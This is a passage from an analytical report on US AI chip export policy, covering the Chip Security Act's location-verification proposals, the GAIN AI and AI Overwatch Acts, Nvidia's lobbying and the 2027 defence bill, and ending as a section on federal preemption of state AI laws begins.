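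After the rule's defeat, the next administration took up the idea of worldwide licensing within a year, and the companies continued their campaign. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) told Congress in June that the Remote Access Security Act, the bill to extend export controls to rented compute, would leave America in second place. Glueck had made the same argument about losing to China against the Diffusion Rule.

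## Proposals to verify the location of exported AI chips

Five days before BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a narrower response to one of the problems behind the rule. The bill would require location verification instead of capping sales by country. Location verification means some way to check that an exported chip is still where the seller said it would be. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill.

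### How chips reach China

Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. BIS knows from its licence records where a chip was supposed to go, but it has very few staff to check whether it stayed there.

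Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the total for 2024 at about 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Any figure for a secret trade is rough, but these two imply similar annual rates.

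Smugglers also prepare for inspectors. In one US prosecution, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, and smugglers can fake them. The bill's supporters prefer to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that the answer came from that chip and not from a substitute. The server then measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

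maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

where the division by two allows for the journey there and back.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city receives a reply from one of them in 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, and the chip is at most 600 km away. The true distance is shorter, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 12.7 milliseconds to answer. The 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out China without revealing the chip's exact address.

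A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes much of China, but a busy network could cause the same delay for a chip in Malaysia. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so honest customers need a landmark server close enough for their chips to pass the test. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That would require a reply in roughly half a millisecond, which is possible only with a nearby server and a direct connection. Showing that a chip is not in China is easier in most countries, though a data centre in northern Vietnam would need a much tighter time limit than one in Malaysia.

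The equipment is cheap by industry standards. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers rented from Google. However, a demonstration on a few chips does not show how often the test would raise false alarms across millions of them.

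Adding more servers would not remove the method's other limits. It cannot find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though a long silence is a reason to investigate. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place. The test also does not reveal what a chip is computing or for whom, so a company in Shenzhen could rent the Malaysian chips over the internet without causing a failed check. Export rules on remote access have to cover that case, and the Commerce Department announced such a rule on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

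### From the first bill to the defence bill

The *Chip Security Act*, as Senator Cotton introduced it in 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. The bill left the choice of technique open. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a considerably different version, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

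That June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House's draft of the 2027 NDAA, the annual defence bill. The table compares the three versions. The June text comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and the committee's version comes from clauses quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

| | Introduced (May 2025) | House committee (March 2026) | Offered for the NDAA (June 2026) |
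|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270 |
| What the exporter must be able to verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| Permitted methods | Any that verify location | Site audits, company attestations, timed signals or others that Commerce accepts | Same as March |
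| Limits on the requirement | Techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" | Same, and only "to the maximum extent practicable" | Techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" and fit Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such reports |
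| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate, within about three years | Commerce may require them, within about four years | Same as March |

The 2025 and 2026 texts also differ on kill switches, features that can disable a chip remotely. The May 2025 bill did not rule them out, and it told Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a working draft dated 15 July 2025, added that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Since the June 2026 amendment repeats this language, the committee's version almost certainly had it too.

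Negotiators from the two chambers then put the Chip Security Act into the compromise text of the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe the result as new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. A House Republican released the compromise text on 8 December 2026. Negotiators could change the terms of Huizenga's June amendment, so the agreed deadlines and exceptions may differ from those in the amendment.

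### Which changes made the duty lighter

The list of permitted methods probably matters more than the longer deadline. Under the later versions, Commerce can rely on audits or attestations alone, without requiring chips to respond to a signal. Audits are useful for data centres that are deliberately cut off from outside networks and could not reply to a landmark server. But Rehman points out that the text calls only for "periodic" inspections. Nuclear inspectors also visit at random or at short notice, so that nobody has time to move the evidence. A smuggler who knew when an auditor was coming could stage dummy servers in a warehouse beforehand.

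Attestations are easier still for the firms allowed to use them. A company headquartered in the United States could certify that it controls and can account for all its chips, if Commerce accepts its assurances. A foreign company would first have to persuade Commerce that it is reliable. Microsoft or Amazon could therefore meet the requirement in Malaysia largely with paperwork, while a Malaysian competitor might face inspectors or timed signals. Stigler's theory of regulation would predict that large American cloud companies will find such a rule tolerable and perhaps useful.

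The June amendment also gave chip makers some protection from foreign competition. Commerce could waive the requirements only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign chips on the market. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before issuing a waiver. The July 2025 draft had required only seven days' notice.

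Two other changes made the duty heavier. The original bill required a company to report only if it came across credible information that something was wrong. Under the committee's version, a failed check would itself lead to a report, after a reasonable time for repairs, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by not looking. The June amendment made this reporting rule optional for Commerce, but it also let Commerce order more firms to supply information for a register of exported chips. The May 2025 bill had limited that power to holders of export licences, and the amendment extended it to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips.

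### Whether the industry caused the changes

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reports that they asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, they also called for validating the technology "at a global deployment scale" first, and said that data centres without outside connections could not comply.

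Several later changes match these complaints. The July 2025 draft extended the deadline to a year and permitted audits. The June 2026 amendment added a feasibility study that Commerce must finish before it imposes the duty. These changes made the duty slower and more flexible, but the associations had asked Congress not to create one until a study was done. The amendment instead put the study in the law, with a deadline and a requirement to follow.

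The order of events does not show who caused the first round of changes. The associations sent their letter in the same month as the draft. If the draft came first, the letter cannot have influenced it, although earlier private conversations might have. There was also a good reason to drop the 180-day deadline regardless of what the industry wanted. Even IAPS, which is optimistic about the technology, thought companies might need six months to put it into use, and the original bill would have given Commerce the same six months to write its rule. Rehman blames industry pressure for the longer deadlines but describes this as an assumption.

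The evidence of industry influence is stronger for the changes made between March and June 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association attacked the bill's feasibility in March. Three months later, the new text tied the duty to a feasibility study, required Commerce to consult the private sector, and made reporting optional. These concessions address the association's objection, but no sponsor of the bill is known to have credited the association with them. The evidence is therefore weaker than in California, where supporters of SB 1047 wrote that companies' warnings had led to the removal of the price list.

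Events outside the lobbying better explain why the bill advanced. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee acted a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China. By December, a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive had given the company's opponents another advantage. The companies seem to have influenced the wording of the duty more than Congress's support for it.

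### Backdoors and kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement that its chips have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia was responding to Chinese authorities' questions about the security of its chips, and it argued that such features were a bad idea in any processor. Timed signals need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, so the statement does not address that method, although it is sometimes treated as the industry's answer to the Chip Security Act. The draft of 15 July already contained the clause on kill switches, so the statement cannot have prompted it.

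The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the clause, under which nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, but which does not prohibit one. The June 2026 version also leaves Commerce's other export powers unchanged. The supporters are right on the narrower point that the bill does not require a kill switch. A landmark server receives a chip's identity and measures how long the chip takes to reply, without changing how the chip works.

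The advocacy group's reply also goes too far in saying that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. Every version of the bill from May 2025 to June 2026 lets Commerce keep a register of exported chips, including each chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. Commerce might never use this power, but foreign customers have to plan for the possibility that it will.

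A more technical objection is that the checking software could itself be insecure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that American and allied governments use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate or even disable them. Supporters answer that the chips already have a feature for proving their identity to a remote computer, which Nvidia sells as a security benefit. That limits the new risk but doesn't remove it, because any added software can have flaws. The June 2026 amendment exempts chips inside the United States and forbids reading the act as an order to weaken their cybersecurity. Engineers would still have to keep a function meant for exported chips from creating a weakness in domestic ones.

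Critics have also compared the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The comparison is technically weak, because timed signals do not read any data, but it is stronger as a warning about how customers may react to American hardware with a function that Washington has demanded.

### Why foreign customers might object anyway

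Nvidia can lose sales if buyers suspect its chips contain a backdoor, even if none exists. A foreign buyer cannot easily inspect all the software inside a chip, and has to trust that an update meant to report location does nothing else. The buyer must also consider what the US government may require later. All three versions of the bill require the Commerce Department to study additional mechanisms, and the later versions let it impose these on new exports. A government that planned to run its hospitals or armed forces on American chips could reasonably see this as a risk, even if it did not intend to smuggle any.

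China has encouraged such doubts. Its authorities questioned Nvidia's chips in 2025, and in July 2026 Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two other measures proposed for the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These complaints are poor evidence that the chips are unsafe, because China wants to sell its own chips and its companies benefit from smuggled ones. They do strongly suggest a commercial danger to Nvidia, which still had some legal sales in China to protect after Washington relaxed controls on certain chips, because Beijing could tell Chinese companies to buy from Huawei without proof of a backdoor.

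How much business Nvidia might lose elsewhere depends on what else customers can buy. Transformer judged Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to be far behind in both quality and quantity, so in the short term most customers who disliked tracking would have had no good alternative. Nvidia would lose business later if distrust led foreign governments to support its competitors for years until their chips were good enough.

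Supporters see location checks as a way to sell more chips. They argue that if the US government can tell that chips sent to Malaysia stay there, it has less reason to restrict exports to Malaysia. The argument is sensible, but the bill offers chip makers little for cooperating. The Commerce Department would only have to recommend ways to relax the controls, and no version of the bill requires the department to adopt them.

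The cost of compliance can hardly be the main reason for resistance, since IAPS's highest estimate for the servers, $12.5 million a year, is about 0.25% of the lowest estimate for the value of chips smuggled in 2024. Fear of losing trust is a more convincing motive. Another is profit, since Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen. David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

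### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

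The only evidence for this conversation is Foster's account. He said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster also benefits from the story.

Even if Foster's account is accurate, the two statements could both be true. The association speaks for many firms, and some may be less able than Nvidia to add the function. A company can also be confident that its engineers could write the software but doubt that the system would work reliably in every country. But the association's phrase describes only part of the bill. Drafts had permitted site audits since July 2025, and audits are neither new nor untested. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification by software was "technically feasible to develop". If Nvidia held that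 view, it let its trade association express a doubt it did not fully share.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A tool that customers choose to run is easier to build than one that must work even when a dishonest customer tries to switch it off or falsify its data. Fleet Intelligence therefore adds to the evidence that Nvidia could meet the bill's requirements, but does not prove that it could meet them in full.

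About a year later, Nvidia went much further and announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS. The announcement came days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate, when Congress seemed likely to require verification anyway. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to political pressure more than to a technical breakthrough. The announcement also makes it hard to argue that verification is infeasible for the customers Nvidia selected.

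Foster already wants a stricter law. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a bill to require licences for operating advanced chips. A chip's licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. A chip without a valid licence would presumably be of little use, so his plan is much closer to a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act. A firm worried that one duty would lead to another could cite this plan, because Foster, a sponsor of the first duty, announced the second before Congress had passed either.

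## Congress's attempts to restrict chip sales to China

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that reach China illegally. Members of Congress have also fought the White House over which chips Nvidia may sell there. Nvidia won in December 2025, when negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. A year later, they put three export-control measures into the next one, including a temporary ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China. The company, the president and the type of bill were the same both times, so the two episodes are a fairly direct test of how long a lobbying victory lasts.

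### First choice for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have made Nvidia, AMD and other chip makers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo.

Suppose Nvidia makes 100,000 chips of one model in a quarter, and American customers want 80,000 of them. Under the bill, Nvidia would have had to fill those orders first, and could then have sold the other 20,000 to Chinese customers if existing export rules allowed it. If American customers wanted 120,000, Chinese customers would have received none. The bill would have blocked sales to China during a shortage, but added little more than paperwork once Nvidia could meet American demand.

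The bill divided the industry. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported it because it would have put them ahead of their Chinese rivals in the queue for chips, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Nvidia had the opposite interest because it depends on a few big customers and benefits from having other buyers. The cloud companies were on the same side as AI safety advocates and members of Congress who favour a hard line on China.

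Stigler's theory describes the cloud companies' position well. Under GAIN, they would not have had to check customers or file reports, and another firm would have borne the cost of guaranteeing their supplies.

### The arguments for and against GAIN

Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. It also called the bill unnecessary, because it would never deprive American customers to serve others. The second claim weakens the first. If American customers already got all the chips they wanted, a rule that put them first would not have seriously restricted Nvidia's sales, though the company would have had to prove that American demand was met. Nvidia could still reasonably object to the delay, since a Chinese buyer might not wait for that proof.

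Supporters said China would use American chips to strengthen its economy and armed forces. This was a serious argument for limiting sales, but a poor justification for GAIN's design, because a chip is equally useful to the Chinese military whether or not an American company turned it down first. The design made more sense as a way to protect American buyers during a shortage, which is also why it appealed to Microsoft and Amazon.

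David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling more chips to China would strengthen America's technological leadership. In this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's products stay dependent on them, while those who cannot buy them give Huawei a guaranteed market. The two sides were partly arguing about different periods. Chinese companies had so little AI compute that large imports would have helped them immediately, whereas any benefit to the United States from keeping them dependent would come later, and only if Beijing let them stay dependent.

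### How GAIN fell out of the 2026 defence bill

The Senate passed a defence bill containing GAIN in October 2025. To stop GAIN, Nvidia only needed the negotiators merging the Senate and House bills to drop that one provision. The White House also lobbied against it. On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left GAIN out of the merged bill.

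Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Washington that day and spoke to reporters outside the office of the Speaker of the House. His visit probably had little to do with GAIN's exclusion, because the news came out the same day. The White House's support mattered more. Its officials were deciding whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best but better than anything China made, and GAIN would have limited how many Nvidia could ship. President Trump approved those sales within days of the decision on GAIN.

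The White House therefore had its own reason to oppose the bill, and outsiders cannot easily separate its preferences from Nvidia's. Huang had a close relationship with Trump, so Nvidia may have helped form the policy the White House then defended. Money alone does not explain the outcome well, since Microsoft and Amazon are also rich and have large lobbying operations, and they lost. The result fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that allies inside government predict success better than resources do.

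By early December 2025, before the final text came out, GAIN's supporters were already working on another bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Act. It would have written the existing limits on chip sales into law so that the administration could not relax them.

### From priority to prohibition

The AI Overwatch Act got further than any other measure. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 after Trump approved the H200 sales, and his committee backed it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had also sponsored GAIN, led the effort in the Senate.

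*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three main provisions in the version that reached the defence bill. Chip makers would be barred for at least 18 months from selling chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The bill would also cover Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, a provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

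GAIN made a sale to China depend on whether an American buyer wanted the chip, whereas American demand is irrelevant under AI Overwatch. In the earlier example, Nvidia could sell none of its 20,000 spare chips to China if they were Blackwells, even if no one else wanted to buy them. If they were H200s, it could sell them with a licence unless Congress blocked the sale.

That second power would rarely stop a president who was determined to go ahead. Congress can normally overturn an executive branch decision only by passing a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Congress has long had a similar power to review arms sales, and presidents have vetoed its attempts to use it. A 30-day review would still force the administration to disclose and defend a sale.

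### Whose $10.5 million?

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) described a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run it. He is also a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying.

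Nvidia supplied only part of the money. Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*, gives a partial breakdown: the association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, and Nvidia spent nearly $5 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, puts Nvidia's reported figure at $4.97 million and could not trace the rest of the CBS total to the filings.

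| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's reported lobbying, 2025 | $4.97 million |
| Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying, 2025 | $1.8 million |
| Not traced in public filings | About $3.7 million |
| Total reported by CBS News | Nearly $10.5 million |

The missing $3.7 million might be spending from 2026 or fees to outside firms, but neither explanation is confirmed. The amounts that can be traced also cover more than one campaign, because lobbying disclosures give a total for each period without dividing it by issue, and both Nvidia and the association had other business in Washington, including taxes and tariffs. Turner adds that the association focused on the Commerce Department, which grants export licences, so part of the money was spent on influencing officials who had no vote on GAIN.

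At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against GAIN. Nvidia reported spending roughly that much on all its lobbying in 2025, so it must have spent less on GAIN.

Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in one recent quarter from less advanced chips alone, according to Faisal, or about $26 million a day. Even the full $10.5 million effort cost less than ten hours of those sales. Nvidia was also not an unusually heavy spender by 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two AI companies together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Anthropic supports strict export controls, so by then some of the lobbying money came from Nvidia's opponents on the issue.

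Nvidia's lobbying staff and its access to officials are better signs of its influence than the total. The staff grew from 4 in 2022 to 34. The company also has access that few others can get, however much they spend. Three people told CBS that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

An anonymous former official of the association told CBS that Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. If this is true, other members' fees helped pay for a fight in which Nvidia had the most at stake. Free-riding usually works the other way, with other companies benefiting from lobbying paid for by the company with the most at stake.

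### The 2027 defence bill before the scandal

By the summer of 2026, Congress had moved most of the way towards the new restrictions. In mid-July, Chow reported that three bills were about to go into the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill: AI Overwatch, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. On 15 July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that Banks had got AI Overwatch into that version. At the time, people outside the government had no public reason to connect Nvidia's chief executive with a spying allegation.

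The chip measures included in July could still fail. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defence bill that month in protest at the war in Iran. The House passed its own on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Negotiators would again decide whether to keep the measures, because the final text, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), is a product of the House's bill and the one the committee had approved in June, before the chip measures were added.

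By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, as Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The same method had worked for Nvidia in 2025, but opponents were now better prepared. Senator Elizabeth Warren publicly attacked Nvidia's influence over policy, and Senate Democrats used Trump's meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping to press for export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

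### What changed in November and December

In early November, news outlets reported that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors have also looked into whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

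Lawmakers and campaigners soon said the news had made new restrictions more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). At that point, the three measures were still candidates for the final bill.

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, issuing an interim final rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Senate had not acted on the Remote Access Security Act in the ten months since the House passed it. Commerce officials had probably prepared at least part of the rule already, since they could hardly have written something so technical from scratch in a week, but the scandal is still a good explanation for why they released it then.

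House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, but they needed one more approval, from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before chairing a televised hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he had not signalled support before.

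Scott made his decision before the hearing, so the hearing cannot explain it, though the prospect of it may have made a refusal harder to defend. The hearing weakened Nvidia's case. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, a retreat from his position in 2025. He also seems to have dropped his opposition to Banks's bill, since Banks asked him how he could now be "for it" after Nvidia had lobbied against it.

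### What the negotiated text contains

The two armed services committees released the agreed text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December 2026. The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages and also covers water projects, forests and the State Department. A member who disliked the chip provisions could vote against them only by voting against the whole bill.

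| Measure | Main requirement | Firms most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; Congress can review other licences; remote access needs a licence | Nvidia, AMD, cloud companies |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters track chips to detect smuggling | Chip makers and their foreign customers |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

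The provision on remote access goes further than the bill the House passed in January, which only authorised Commerce to require licences. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new text would oblige Commerce to require them. The provision would also make Commerce's November rule harder to undo, because the department can rescind a rule by itself, as it decided to do with the Diffusion Rule, but cannot repeal a law.

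The MATCH Act addresses a different weakness in the controls, which is that China needs fewer of Nvidia's chips if it can buy the machines to make its own. The leading suppliers of those machines include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States cannot simply order foreign companies to stop selling, but it can forbid them to use American technology in the machines they export. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones.

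Negotiators softened this part. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the agreed text allows this with US permission. The concession is substantial because the machines need regular maintenance and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. McGuire says the act would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy today. No public account explains who obtained the change, though ASML and the Dutch government both had an obvious interest in it.

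As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text. The House could vote within days, and the bill would then go to the Senate and the president. Trump said in July that he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him a bill on voter identification. But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wanted the money for defence and the Iran war too much to veto the bill over chips.

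### Did the lobbying only buy time?

If the bill becomes law, Nvidia's victory over GAIN will have lasted about a year. The delay seems to have brought Nvidia less than it hoped. The company won permission to sell H200s in China, but by December 2026 it had stopped selling them and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

AI Overwatch is clearly stricter than GAIN for Nvidia's best chips, because it bans sales that GAIN would have allowed once American orders were filled. The ban would make less practical difference than it might seem, since those chips were already off limits. Trump had been open to selling China a weaker version of Blackwell, but members of his cabinet opposed it, and a year later the chips still couldn't be sold there. For the next 18 months, the ban would mainly stop him from deciding to allow sales, perhaps as part of a trade deal with Beijing. GAIN might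 have been tougher on the H200. It would have blocked every sale while American orders went unfilled, whereas AI Overwatch leaves the decision with the administration unless Congress can overcome a veto.

The package is much broader than GAIN, and the change matters most for cloud companies. GAIN would have moved Microsoft and Amazon up the queue for chips. The 2027 text would instead require them to identify their Chinese customers through its licences for remote access. Both companies backed tighter controls when the burden would have fallen on Nvidia, but under the new text they would bear some of it themselves.

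The SAFE Act was under way before GAIN's defeat was final, so many of the same lawmakers would probably have pursued stronger limits even if GAIN had passed. The evidence therefore does not show that Nvidia's lobbying backfired, or that the company would have done better to accept GAIN. Trump's approval of the H200 sales probably did more to provoke Congress than the loss of GAIN. That decision was also a success for Nvidia, and it gave lawmakers a reason to take some of the power over licences away from the president. The extent of Nvidia's success may therefore have provoked resistance, much as Patashnik's account of policy feedback would predict.

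### How much the scandal explains

The scandal cannot explain the content of the three measures or who supported them, because all three were in line for the defence bill four months earlier. The Business Times also reports that they had been in the works for months, though it says criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to back the package. The outcome that looked likely in July was still far from certain, because GAIN had reached a similar stage in October 2025 and negotiators removed it even though the full Senate had voted for it.

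The best evidence that the scandal mattered is that Scott gave his approval three and a half weeks after the news broke. He has not said publicly that the scandal changed his mind, and he might have agreed anyway once the leaders of both chambers had. Still, Nvidia's most valuable ally in 2025 was the White House, and the scandal made it much more awkward for any politician to defend the company publicly. The White House is not known to have fought the 2027 provisions as it fought GAIN. Even so, on the day Scott agreed, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at no more than 65%.

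Evidence of smuggling explains the Chip Security Act well. The bill advanced soon after the Super Micro indictment, and the Megaspeed investigation made smuggling harder to ignore. But smuggling is a weak argument for AI Overwatch's ban, which covers sales the government could otherwise license, and it has little to do with the MATCH Act.

Anger at Nvidia's lobbying was most visible among people who already opposed the company, and no lawmaker is known to have switched sides because of it. Banks had sponsored GAIN, and Warren had been attacking Nvidia's influence since at least September. CBS reported the $10.5 million only two days before Scott agreed, when the leaders of both chambers may already have settled the matter.

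The most likely explanation is that Congress had built a majority for tighter controls before November, and that the scandal removed the protection that had let Nvidia defeat a similar majority the year before. Without the scandal, the negotiators might well have dropped or weakened AI Overwatch again. The Chip Security Act had a better chance of surviving because it had passed its House committee with no votes against and did not restrict legal sales.

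## Campaign money and the push to block state AI laws

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang was in Washington in December 2025 to argue against limits on chip sales, but he also objected to state AI laws. "State-by-state AI regulation would drag this industry into a halt," he warned, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Much of the technology industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and investors and AI developers were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections with the same aim. If they had succeeded, no state could have revived the customer checks that California's legislature passed in SB 1047.

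### Why firms want one rule, a weak rule or none

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Both are called preemption. When Congress preempts state law, it normally sets a national rule at the same time, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The national rule may set a minimum that states can exceed or a maximum that they cannot.

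Suppose 20 states regulate AI. Each year, a company spends $2 million on legal and administrative work for each state's law and $60 million on audits that only the strictest law requires, for a total of $100 million. A national law that replaced the state laws would reduce the total to $62 million if it kept the audits and $2 million if it didn't. The company would therefore save $38 million by following one law instead of 20, and another $60 million if that law didn't require audits. A company that asks for "one national standard" may want either saving or both, so the request means little unless the company says how strict the standard should be.

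Banning state laws without replacing them with a federal rule would save the full $100 million. A company might still prefer a weak federal law, because it would leave less of a gap for a later Congress to fill.

### The ten-year moratorium

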